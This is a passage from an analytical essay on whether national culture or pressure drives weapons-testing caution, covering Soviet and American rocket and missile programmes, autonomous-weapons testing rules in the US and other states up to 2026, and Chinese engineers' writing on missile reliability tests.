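The stage was too big to transport, so workers had to assemble it at the launch site in Kazakhstan, and the stand would have had to be there too. According to Chertok, Korolev complained in December 1964 about an estimate of "a hundred million" (presumably roubles) and three to four years, with no firing before 1968. Chertok reconstructed this conversation from memory, with hindsight and as a friend of Voskresenskiy, so the exact figures are less reliable than the decree.

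Money explains a good deal of the difference between Soviet and American testing. Korolev said in April 1964 that the Ministry of Defence had practically stopped paying for construction at the launch site. Planners had already submitted cost figures that they knew were too low, because officials had warned them not to frighten the Politburo. Two rival designers, Vladimir Chelomey and Mikhail Yangel, were competing for the same funds with their own heavy rockets. Asif Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that managerial gridlock, technological limits and economic shortages troubled the N1 from the beginning. The United States spent about $25 billion on its lunar programme and could afford to destroy a stage on a test stand.

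The deadlines did as much harm as the shortage of money. In 1962 the government ordered flight tests to begin in 1965, and in June 1964 it allowed a delay of one year. A decree that August set the landing for 1967–68. NASA's history of the Soviet programme stresses the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, in November 1967, for which Soviet enterprises had to present the Party with a "gift". A test stand that would not be ready until 1968 looked useless on this schedule.

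But the N1 did not fly until February 1969. Had construction begun in 1964, the stand might have been ready just before the first launch. The false deadline ruled out a test that the real schedule may have allowed. Valeriy Kalmykov, the minister responsible for radio electronics, said in 1963 that the lunar project needed six or seven years rather than three. Chertok admitted to him that the engineers feared an indefinite delay if they proposed a later date.

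The Soviet Union also started late. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it entered the race to land on the moon more than three years after President Kennedy announced the American goal in May 1961. Both programmes had fixed deadlines, but the Soviet one had roughly half the time, which would have put the same pressure on a cautious state.

### Whether the missing test doomed the N1

The first N1 failed 68.7 seconds after liftoff on 21 February 1969, according to RussianSpaceWeb. A fire had broken out at the base of the rocket, and the engine control system shut everything down. On 3 July an engine's turbopump exploded just as the second N1 lifted off. The explosion wrecked neighbouring engines. The fuelled rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, according to daviddarling.info's *N-1*. Two more flights failed, one after 51 seconds in June 1971 and the other after 107 seconds in November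 1972. The government cancelled the lunar programme in May 1974, when a fifth rocket was nearly complete.

A full firing on the ground would probably have revealed the vibration and fire hazards behind the first flight's failure, and perhaps how one broken engine could disable others. It would have helped less with the third flight, which went into an uncontrolled roll, because a stand holds the rocket still. The fourth rocket blew up after several engines shut down as planned near the end of the first-stage burn, a sequence engineers could have rehearsed on a stand. The missing test therefore does not account for every failure, but without it the engineers had to look for basic faults by launching complete rockets, about one a year.

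Engineering culture may also explain part of the Soviet approach. Missile designers were used to flying a weapon, finding what broke and flying again, and this method had produced the R-7. Voskresenskiy accused Korolev of hoping that if the N1 did not fly the first time, it might fly the second. The method makes sense when rockets are fairly cheap and a factory can soon supply another, but very little sense when each one weighs about 2,800 tonnes and can destroy the launch site. Yet Voskresenskiy and Tabakov came from the same engineering culture as Korolev and wanted to test the way the Americans did. Korolev had more authority than they did.

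### NASA's decision to fly every stage at once

The Americans also dropped a cautious testing practice to meet a deadline. Wernher von Braun's rocket team normally added working stages one at a time, which made it easier to tell which stage had caused a failure. The first Saturn I, launched in October 1961, had only one working stage, the bottom one, and the team intended to introduce the larger Saturn V in a similar way.

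In September 1963, two NASA officials estimated the chance of landing on the moon by the end of the decade at about one in ten. That autumn George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed programme, alarmed von Braun's engineers by ordering that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages live and a real spacecraft. Mueller argued that engineers learned too little from flights with dummy stages to justify the cost, and that if the lower stages worked, they might as well use the flight to learn about the upper ones.

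The first Saturn V flight succeeded on 9 November 1967. On the second, on 4 April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third-stage engine failed to restart in orbit. Crossed wires caused one of the shutdowns. NASA nevertheless put three astronauts on the next Saturn V, which took them around the moon that December.

Ground testing made this gamble much safer than it looks. Mueller had removed steps from the flight programme, but NASA kept its test stands and the money to use them. However, ground testing also helped to hide one of the faults. Small fuel lines to the upper-stage engines' igniters had survived firings on the ground because frost from the surrounding air formed on them and damped their vibration. In a vacuum no frost formed, and the lines broke. Engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber, redesigned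 the lines and tested them again before the crewed flight.

The N1 also flew with every stage live on its first launch. The two programmes therefore took a similar approach to flight testing and differed mainly in their ground testing.

American ground tests were not always careful either. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo cabin during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen but had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. Despite their reputation for recklessness, the Soviets used ordinary air in their crewed spacecraft, which reduced the risk of fire.

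### The R-16 and Vostok in 1960

By the autumn of 1960 the Soviet Union badly needed a practical intercontinental missile, because the R-7, which had put the first satellite in orbit, made a poor weapon. Nikita Khrushchev had just told the United Nations that his country was producing rockets "like sausages", but the new missile, Yangel's R-16, had never flown.

Crews fuelled the first R-16 missile at the Tyuratam range in Kazakhstan, and on 23 October 1960 it developed a serious propellant leak. The state commission postponed the launch by a day and ordered repairs with the tanks still full. The commission's chairman, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, also commanded the Strategic Missile Forces, which would receive the weapon. Half an hour before the planned launch on 24 October, about 200 people were still near the pad, including Nedelin, who had scoffed at suggestions that he leave.

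The second-stage engine then started by itself and ignited the fuel in the stage below. The control system had no circuit to block such a stray command. Published death tolls range from 92 to 165, with one careful reconstruction giving 126. Nedelin died, but Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke. The government said Nedelin had died in an air crash and did not change its account until 1989.

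The commission skipped the safe procedure of draining the missile and clearing the pad before working on it. The Soviet system of holding trials under the military customer offered no protection, because the customer was in the greatest hurry. An independent safety officer with the power to stop the countdown might have saved more lives than another year of factory trials.

In the same months, some of the same people were much more careful with Vostok, the spacecraft that would carry the first human into orbit. In September 1960 Korolev and ten other leading specialists signed a document that listed backups and safety measures for its main systems. In it, they warned that the missile industry's usual practices were no longer adequate. Nedelin also chaired the state commission for Vostok. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a crewed launch for December, to beat the American Mercury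 programme.

By the end of 1960, only one of five Vostok test launches had ended in a safe return from orbit, and that spacecraft had needed a backup system to point itself correctly for re-entry. Two of the launches had failed in December. In January 1961 the commission required two successful flights of the crewed version without a pilot before anyone could fly in it. Both took place in March, and Yuri Gagarin flew on 12 April. The Americans were just as careful. After a Redstone rocket carrying a chimpanzee flew too fast in January, von Braun insisted on another flight without a crew, which took place on 24 March. That delayed Alan Shepard's flight until May, and the United States lost its chance to put the first person in space.

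Soviet officials were much more careful with Vostok than with the R-16, a difference that national character cannot explain. They stood to lose more if Vostok failed. A cosmonaut's death could have ruined a triumph meant for the whole world, whereas the state could and did hide the deaths of soldiers and technicians at a secret range.

### The race to put missiles on submarines

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US Navy moved up the date for its first Polaris missile submarine by about three years. The submarine, the *George Washington*, left on its first patrol in November 1960. The missile worked well enough, but many of its warheads later turned out to be defective.

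A nuclear warhead should not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off at a single point, for instance when someone drops the warhead. The Polaris warhead failed a test of this property, with a blast equivalent to about 100 tonnes of TNT, just before a nuclear testing moratorium that President Eisenhower had agreed to began on 31 October 1958. Designers could not prove a new warhead with a nuclear test during the moratorium, so they placed a neutron-absorbing wire inside the hollow core to prevent an accidental chain reaction. A small motor was supposed to pull the wire out when the warhead was armed.

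The wire became brittle in storage. If it broke as the motor pulled it, part of it would stay in the core and the warhead would be a dud. By the mid-1960s, an estimated half to three-quarters of the worst-affected version would have failed, and the weapons laboratory had to rebuild the warheads. Nobody fired the missiles in war, so the defect only made the deterrent weaker than American leaders believed.

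In May 1962, after nuclear testing had resumed, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead over the Pacific, and the warhead exploded as intended. One success is very weak evidence of reliability. By the formula for a test record with no failures, a single successful trial rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A stockpile in which three-quarters of the warheads were duds would pass the test one time in four. The wire also deteriorated with age, so a success in 1962 did not show that the warheads in the stockpile in 1966 would work.

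The moratorium and the race with the Soviet Union together prevented the nuclear tests, and neither reflects a national willingness to accept duds. But the moratorium still allowed people to store the wires, pull them out and count how many broke, so it does not excuse the whole failure.

The Soviet navy was hurrying to answer Polaris. Shipbuilders laid down K-19, the first Soviet nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles, in October 1958, and it was in service by the spring of 1961. On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its two reactors lost coolant. The submarine had no built-in backup cooling system, so crew members entered the reactor compartment and welded together an improvised one. It stopped the overheating, but building it exposed them to enormous doses of radiation.

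Eight men died within weeks. Some counts of the accident's deaths exceed twenty because they include men who died over the next few years, though the cause of those later deaths is harder to establish. The navy eventually replaced both reactors. Some people blame the leak on careless welding at the shipyard, while others blame an earlier test in which workers put the cooling circuit under about twice its normal pressure.

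The submarine K-19 underwent sea trials, although it is often cited as having skipped its tests. The trials revealed problems, including flooding during a deep dive. Its captain, Nikolai Zateyev, later said that the navy had accepted a boat that was not ready. The political leadership, the navy and the shipbuilders shared responsibility for that haste, whereas in the R-16 case a single commission gave the fatal orders. More hours at sea would not necessarily have helped, since the navy could see without testing that K-19 lacked a backup cooling system.

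### How far the two styles survived pressure

The longest-lasting difference between Soviet and American testing was in acceptance testing, which checks the actual engines and stages that will fly. According to Chertok, the two countries tested individual engine designs in much the same way, but the Soviet industry took about twenty years to match American acceptance tests. It did so with Energiya, a heavy rocket that first flew in 1987. The long delay suggests a settled habit but not a fixed national trait, since Soviet engineers adopted the American practice when their government paid for a new rocket with reusable engines and proper test facilities.

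Rivalry made both sides abandon normal caution, but they cut different tests. NASA cut intermediate flights and kept its ground tests, while the N1's managers skipped the most important ground test and relied on flights. Much of this difference came from funding and the late Soviet start. The Polaris warhead is a closer match for the Soviet cases because the United States fielded it without a test that its designers would normally have required.

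Pressure did not always reduce testing. In the spring of 1961, when both countries were competing to launch the first human into space, each delayed its crewed launch for further uncrewed test flights. This is the opposite of what we would expect if rivals simply cut tests as a race gets closer, as some formal models assume.

Most of these episodes are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often haste leads to disaster. Suppose a country runs 100 weapons programmes and cuts tests in 30 of them. If 3 of those 30 end in disaster, and 1 of the other 70 does, a historian who studies only the disasters will find cut tests in three out of four cases and miss the 27 hurried programmes that avoided disaster. Ranking the two countries by their known disasters would also be unreliable, because the two countries ran different numbers of programmes and hid their failures to different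 degrees. Soviet censors suppressed the truth about the R-16 for almost thirty years, and a fault like the one in the Polaris warheads could easily have stayed secret in either country, since it killed nobody.

The tanks and aircraft Alexander discusses are a somewhat better sample, because Western analysts studied whatever hardware they could get, whether or not it had failed. But analysts can learn much more from hardware about how engineers designed a weapon than about how long they tested it.

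## National and international rules on testing autonomous weapons

Written rules show more directly than captured hardware how much testing a state intends to do. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026.

### What the American directive requires

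The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing, regardless of the programme's procurement route or whether the Pentagon testing office oversees it. Testers must look for unplanned behaviour, probe the software as a hacker would, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI with new data. The tests should show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

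Testing continues after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, they have to check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's testing office can order extra trials for each new operating state, such as searching or attacking. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

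None of these clauses contains a number, so a programme with 30 clean trials and one with 3,000 could both claim to have tested rigorously. The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to be set through work overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the new version is also less strict than the old one. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved properly, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which is arguably a more accurate description of what trials can prove.

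The directive comes closest to stating a risk tolerance in its definition of failure. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable for each weapon. The drafters added that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

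Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. In the first review, the officials check that a testing plan exists. In the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor the weapon in service. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version.

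Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision, by firing at objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

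A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed warship would therefore normally be exempt from the review, but a weapon like the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars without supervision, would need it. Exempt weapons must still go through developmental and operational trials.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not extend to the section on testing, but in practice it removes the point at which a senior official has to confirm that the tests were good enough. The managers of a rushed programme could run a few weak trials, call them sufficient and field the weapon. Congress included a provision on these waivers in the fiscal 2026 defence act, and the Institute for Law & AI lists it among the act's notable AI measures.

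It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report which found that, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. The rule may have worked as a deterrent, with programme managers avoiding proposals for weapons that would need approval. Managers may instead have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or the reviews may have been secret. The public record is consistent with all three explanations, which imply quite different levels of caution.

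### The 2026 dispute over definitions and the defence bill

By 2026 the directive's basic terms were in dispute. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan favoured updating the definitions over replacing them.

Small differences in wording can change which weapons count as autonomous. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, and a bill in the U.S. Congress, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, keeps that phrase. Another bill, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would cover weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. An armed drone might pick out tanks on its own, mark them on a screen and wait for an operator to choose one. The directive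 treats such a drone as semi-autonomous, but Schiff's wording, read literally, would make it an autonomous weapon. The number of weapons in the American arsenal counted as autonomous could therefore rise sharply without any change to the weapons themselves. Comparisons between countries that use different definitions are unreliable for the same reason.

The directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would have put the existing review process into law and added criteria for testing and verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let an operator supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. Senators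 also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was trying to speed up adoption while tightening the rules.

The committee also proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more useful than another general demand for rigour, because near misses are usually much more common than accidents, and engineers who collect them across all the services can find a rare fault sooner than a single programme could. Recording them depends on units being willing to report their own mistakes, and habits could greatly affect that willingness.

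The draft was less clear about who should judge the tests. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons worked in realistic conditions. The bill also permitted a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. PRIA, a bill-tracking service, writes in its summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, that the head of that command would be the main operational test authority for such systems. A commander who wants the weapons would then judge whether they are ready, much as Marshal Nedelin did with the R-16 missile in 1960.

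A May 2026 text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have given the secretary of defense a year to revise the directive. The revised policy would sort systems by mission, degree of autonomy and possible consequences, and match operational testing to the risk. It would also include procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after major software changes, and allow conditional or temporary use. Congress would receive reports twice a year through 2032 on which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

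The two committees wrote these texts within weeks of each other for the same armed forces. The Senate's version put more weight on fixed requirements, and the House's put more on speed and flexibility. That difference came from who sat on each committee and what they bargained over, not from national culture.

Both bills stalled in July. The Senate committee had approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), but the House rejected the proposed terms for debating its own. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate motion to move towards debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because such motions need 60 votes.

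Negotiators had a compromise defence bill ready by early December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It authorises $1.141 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026), and has sections on regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones and the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels. Its section on an alternative testing pathway for selected programmes has the same title as one in the Senate committee's bill, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces. It is less clear whether the compromise keeps the Senate's wider rules for autonomous weapons and its incident repository.

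One section of the compromise bars trainee pilots from flying the T-7, an ordinary training jet, until testing and corrective work are done. Legislators can evidently restrict the use of a particular machine until its tests are finished, and such a ban is easier to enforce than a general requirement for sufficient confidence.

### Rules in other countries

Britain's main rule is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which the Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936. It applies to all military AI, including office software. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the risks and gather evidence, including test results, throughout a system's life. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The level of British scrutiny therefore depends mainly on how much harm a system could do, whereas the American senior review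 depends mainly on whether the machine selects the target.

Japan's Ministry of Defense issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on defence equipment that uses AI. Officials first class a project as high or low risk. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, meant to stop weapons that could kill without human involvement, and a technical review of matters such as reliability, safety and whether operators can understand the system. Most of this happens early in development, so the guidelines could stop a bad project before anyone builds it. They give little information about how long Japanese troops would try out a system that passed.

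Other governments have published principles more often than test requirements. France's defence ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. In October 2024, India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, whose criteria include reliability, safety and transparency. Russia's defence ministry published a general concept for weapons with AI in 2022. Israel, which exports some of the most autonomous weapons in service, has published very little on how it tests them. In most of these countries, the requirement to hold trials comes from general procurement rules written with tanks and aircraft in mind.

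| | Operational testing required | Who tests | Who may waive testing | Results public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, on every procurement route | The services, with the Pentagon testing office approving plans for major programmes | The directive names nobody | Some summaries |
| Britain | Testing required throughout a system's life | Project teams and the services | Unclear | Not routinely |
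| Japan | Yes, under general equipment rules | The Self-Defense Forces | Unclear | Not routinely |
| France | Yes, under general procurement rules | The procurement agency and the services | Unclear | Not routinely |
| South Korea | Yes, under procurement law | The service that will use the weapon | Unclear | Not routinely |
| India | Yes, under general procurement rules | The service that will use the weapon | Unclear | Not routinely |
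| Russia | Yes, as state trials | A commission in which the military customer has a leading role | Unclear | No |
| Israel | Unclear | The defence ministry and armed forces | Unclear | Rarely |

In their written rules, nearly all these states expect soldiers to test a weapon before relying on it. Any large differences in caution would have to lie in how many tests they run, what they count as a pass and how easily an official can waive the rules. Governments publish less about these matters than about any other part of testing.

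### Legal review and its need for test data

A review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must determine whether a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but only a small minority are publicly known to have a standing review procedure, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. The protocol does not prescribe a method, provide for an outside check or oblige states to publish the result.

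Whether a state has joined the protocol is a poor guide to whether it reviews new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974, three years before diplomats adopted it. Israel has not joined either, but has said that its lawyers review new weapons. India is also not a member, while Russia, China, Japan and South Korea are.

For an ordinary shell, lawyers can work largely from the design: what it is made of, how far the fragments fly and how accurately a crew can aim it. For an autonomous weapon they also need error rates from tests, and the same rates can mean very different things in different places. Suppose that a weapon searches an area containing L rocket launchers and V civilian lorries. It recognises a launcher with probability s and mistakes a lorry for a launcher with probability f. If it examines every vehicle once and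 attacks whatever it takes for a launcher, the expected number of wrong attacks, as a share of all expected attacks, is

W = fV / (sL + fV)

Suppose that on a test range a weapon attacks 95% of the launchers and 2% of the lorries it encounters. At those rates, about 4% of its attacks would hit lorries in an area with 10 launchers and 20 lorries. With 10 launchers and 500 lorries, as on a busy road, the figure would be 51%. A lawyer could reasonably approve the weapon for the first area and refuse it for the second, even though its test scores are the same.

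The formula also shows how much testing an approval might need. If reviewers would accept at most one wrong attack in twenty on the busy road, f could be no higher than 0.1%. By the rule of three, testers would have to show the weapon about 3,000 lorries and see it make no mistakes to support that figure. The lorries would have to differ enough in type, load, lighting and angle to count as independent trials. The law sets no numerical limit, but it requires commanders to direct attacks at military targets and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they cannot do either without some idea of the error rate.

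Legal reviews are also hard to time when a weapon's software keeps changing. Under the American directive, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. They have little more than a design and a test plan for the preliminary review, and the test results they can use for the full one apply only to the version tested. An army that retrains its weapon's software every few weeks would need either very fast legal reviews or clear limits on what engineers may change without a new one.

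A weapon can pass legal review without being ready for combat. Lawyers could approve a missile that nearly always misses if its misses endangered few civilians, even though troops who depended on it could die.

### International commitments

The most specific international promise on testing is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. Endorsing states agree that they should test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses and throughout its life, check that systems that keep learning have not lost their safety features, and carry out legal reviews. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

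Its testing language closely follows a principle that the American defence secretary adopted in February 2020 and the Department of Defense repeats in the directive. Governments from Japan to Malawi thus endorsed a sentence that began as Department of Defense policy. The wording is similar in many countries because diplomats circulated a text, so it is not evidence that the countries' engineers have similar habits.

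Support for such promises has weakened. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn report that only 35 countries endorsed the outcome of the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About sixty had endorsed the outcome of each of the earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024. The United States and China did not endorse the 2026 outcome, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

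The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, so its position changed within two years. Its government also changed in that time, while its engineering culture can hardly have changed so fast. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the weak support to wider geopolitical divisions, particularly between the United States and Europe, and to smaller states' reluctance to commit while their relations with Washington were uncertain. They also warn that armed forces are adopting AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies" and have little chance to learn from each other.

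Talks at the United Nations have been slower. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists ten countries that were investing heavily in the technology and had consistently resisted a binding treaty: the United States, Australia, Britain, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Turkey.

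These ten countries have little in common culturally. Russia and South Korea score high on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index, while Britain and China score low. But all ten have a stake in the weapons. The clinic campaigns for a treaty and has an interest in naming the treaty's opponents, but the list still fits poorly with the expectation that cautious cultures favour strict rules.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group's report of September 2026, including its working definition, is not binding. Even if governments had agreed on a new protocol to the convention that autumn, it would have taken effect only six months after twenty states had consented to it. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force, and Article 36 remained the main treaty rule requiring that they be examined before use.

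### Inferring culture from rules

A written rule records what its drafters wanted, or wanted others to think they wanted. Officials may draft a strict rule because engineers already test carefully, or to make them do so. Alexander argued that American weapons projects are heavily regulated because authority over them is scattered. If so, a long directive is a sign that many offices have to agree, and a country with a short rule and a strong chief designer might test just as much.

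The absence of a published testing rule is even harder to interpret, because a secretive state may have a strict rule and not disclose it. The Soviet Union held state trials for decades while telling outsiders almost nothing about them, and foreigners can see only some of Russia's and China's military standards. Suppose that half of all states have a strict internal rule on testing, and that an open state with such a rule publishes it 80% of the time, while a secretive one does so 10% of the time. If an open state has published nothing, the chance that it has a strict rule falls from 50% to 17%. For a secretive state it falls only to 47%, so the absence of a published rule is almost no evidence that the state lacks one. These percentages are invented, but any similar figures would give the same pattern.

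Ranking countries by the number of rules they publish would therefore mostly measure how open they are. The United States would come first, partly because Congress demands documents and campaign groups read them.

Changes in a country's rules are more useful, but only if someone can observe the testing before and after the change. The texts of the 2012 and 2023 directives are not enough by themselves, because a reader can't tell from them whether engineers respect the rule or treat it as paperwork.

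## What Chinese military engineers write about testing

American writers on military AI often assume that China will accept more risk than the United States in fielding new weapons. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that the PLA could rush to deploy weapons that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable under actual operational conditions". According to Army Times, an American commission on AI reported that China and Russia had already used unreliable autonomous weapons and were unlikely to hold to American ethical and legal standards.

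Kania's reasons concern China's situation more than its culture. Chinese leaders want to catch up with a stronger rival and might neglect testing as they do so. The PLA also has no recent combat experience, so its officers may expect too much of new technology. Both reasons would apply to any ambitious country that trails a rival and has an army without recent combat experience. Kania also thought the PLA was fairly pragmatic about safety, and saw no clear evidence that it was more eager than other armed forces to remove people from decisions. As of 2020, the PLA had published nothing about how it tests weapons, so Kania was predicting behaviour that outsiders could not observe.

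Chinese engineers do publish a great deal for each other, however, and some of it is about testing.

### Complaints in Chinese journals, 2020–2022

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding the technology most useful. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at other universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 listed no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

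Several authors wrote, as the Pentagon has, that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation. Some objected to the cost of trials, and others noted that trials can be dangerous. They had no agreed test standards and no good way to measure how "intelligent" a system is, which made such systems hard to trust. They asked for better simulations, standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Some wanted manufacturers to test every sensor, network and drone separately before anyone tested the swarm.

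Other complaints were more specific to China. The country has not fought a war in over four decades, so its engineers have little combat data, and some of the data they use comes from exercises much milder than real fighting. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper. These problems affect testing as well as training, because a weapon tested on data from mild exercises will probably look better than it is.

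Most of the Chinese authors believed that the United States was ahead. A team at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick thinks is an overstatement. Meanwhile, American officials worried that China would overtake them. If both sides think they are behind, both have a reason to hurry to catch up, whatever their cultures.

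These writers generally favoured developing the weapons despite the dangers, and some recommended more autonomy because an enemy can jam radio links. Relying less on those links may mean leaving more decisions to software that other engineers distrust.

Bresnick cautions that the Chinese authors may not know about the PLA's newest systems or be free to discuss them, and does not claim that they influence decisions. Censorship could also have removed the harshest criticism. But Bresnick may have exaggerated the problems by treating a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the author thought China lacked it. Bresnick did this because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. The inference is reasonable, although test engineers in any country tend to recommend more testing.

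Bresnick searched for AI together with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence", so the search could easily have missed specialised papers on test methods. The 59 articles made up 45% of those read, but an article counted if it discussed any obstacle, such as poor sensors or slow data links, so the percentage does not measure concern about testing. Without a matched set of American articles, the study also cannot establish which country's engineers worry more. The findings do make it hard to believe that Chinese specialists are unaware of the risks or indifferent to them.

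### Fifteen missile firings instead of eight

A specific rule for approving weapons is better evidence than general complaints. South China Morning Post's *China steps up number of missile tests in drive to boost reliability* (2021) describes a paper by Li Gencheng and colleagues at the China Airborne Missile Academy in Luoyang. A new air-to-air missile previously had to hit a moving target in eight tests before mass production. The requirement rose to 15 after problems with deliveries and "unstable quality", which the high command wanted solved first. Other trials, such as exposure to electromagnetic pulses, brought the total to about 20.

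By the formula for a clean test record, eight hits without a miss rule out only failure rates above about 31%, and 15 rule out rates above about 18%. The PLA proposed requiring either 15 hits without a miss or at most one miss in 27 firings, but its contractors protested that a new missile would have less than a 20% chance of passing. Under the compromise, the contractor builds 50 missiles, the PLA picks 15 at random to fire, and the missile passes if no more than two of them miss.

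The table compares the rules, assuming that the firings are independent and that the old rule allowed no misses. The second column applies to a missile that only just passes.

| Rule | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of passing if 10% of missiles fail | Chance of passing if 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 8 hits in 8 firings | Above 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Proposed: 15 in 15 | Above 18% | 21% | 4% |
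| Proposed: at least 26 in 27 | Above 16% | 23% | 2% |
| Agreed: at least 13 in 15 | Above 36% | 82% | 40% |

On these assumptions, the agreed rule is easier to pass than the old one, even though it requires nearly twice as many firings. If the old rule allowed one miss in eight, the new one is somewhat stricter, since a missile that fails one time in five would have passed the old test half the time. In either case, the extra firings give engineers more failures to study, and random selection stops a manufacturer from submitting its eight best missiles.

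The chance of 15 straight hits falls below 20% only if more than about 10% of missiles fail, so the contractors apparently expected at least that many failures. The PLA's demand looks like ordinary statistical practice. *考虑生产方风险的航空装备外场可靠性评估方法*, a Chinese paper on judging aircraft reliability from flight trials, gives 20% as the usual "user's risk", the chance of accepting equipment that falls short of its requirement. The paper borrows part of its method from American military standards. A missile with exactly 90% reliability would hit 15 times in a row 21% of the time, close to that 20%.

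The military customer wanted stricter tests, the manufacturers resisted, and the cost of firing missiles limited what either side could accept. This looks much more like an ordinary dispute between a buyer and its suppliers, and is hard to reconcile with a culture indifferent to unproven weapons. However, the missiles were conventional, and the details come from a newspaper's summary of Li's paper.

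The same newspaper article contains evidence of haste. Liu Yan, a senior engineer in Beijing, and colleagues wrote that missiles used to undergo long trials in deserts, on islands and in other harsh places, but China now had too many new weapons for this. The PLA responded with a central task force on missile reliability and new facilities where engineers could control the environment and test faster. Whether these trials are as good as the old ones depends on how well the test chambers reproduce months of exposure to sand or salt air.

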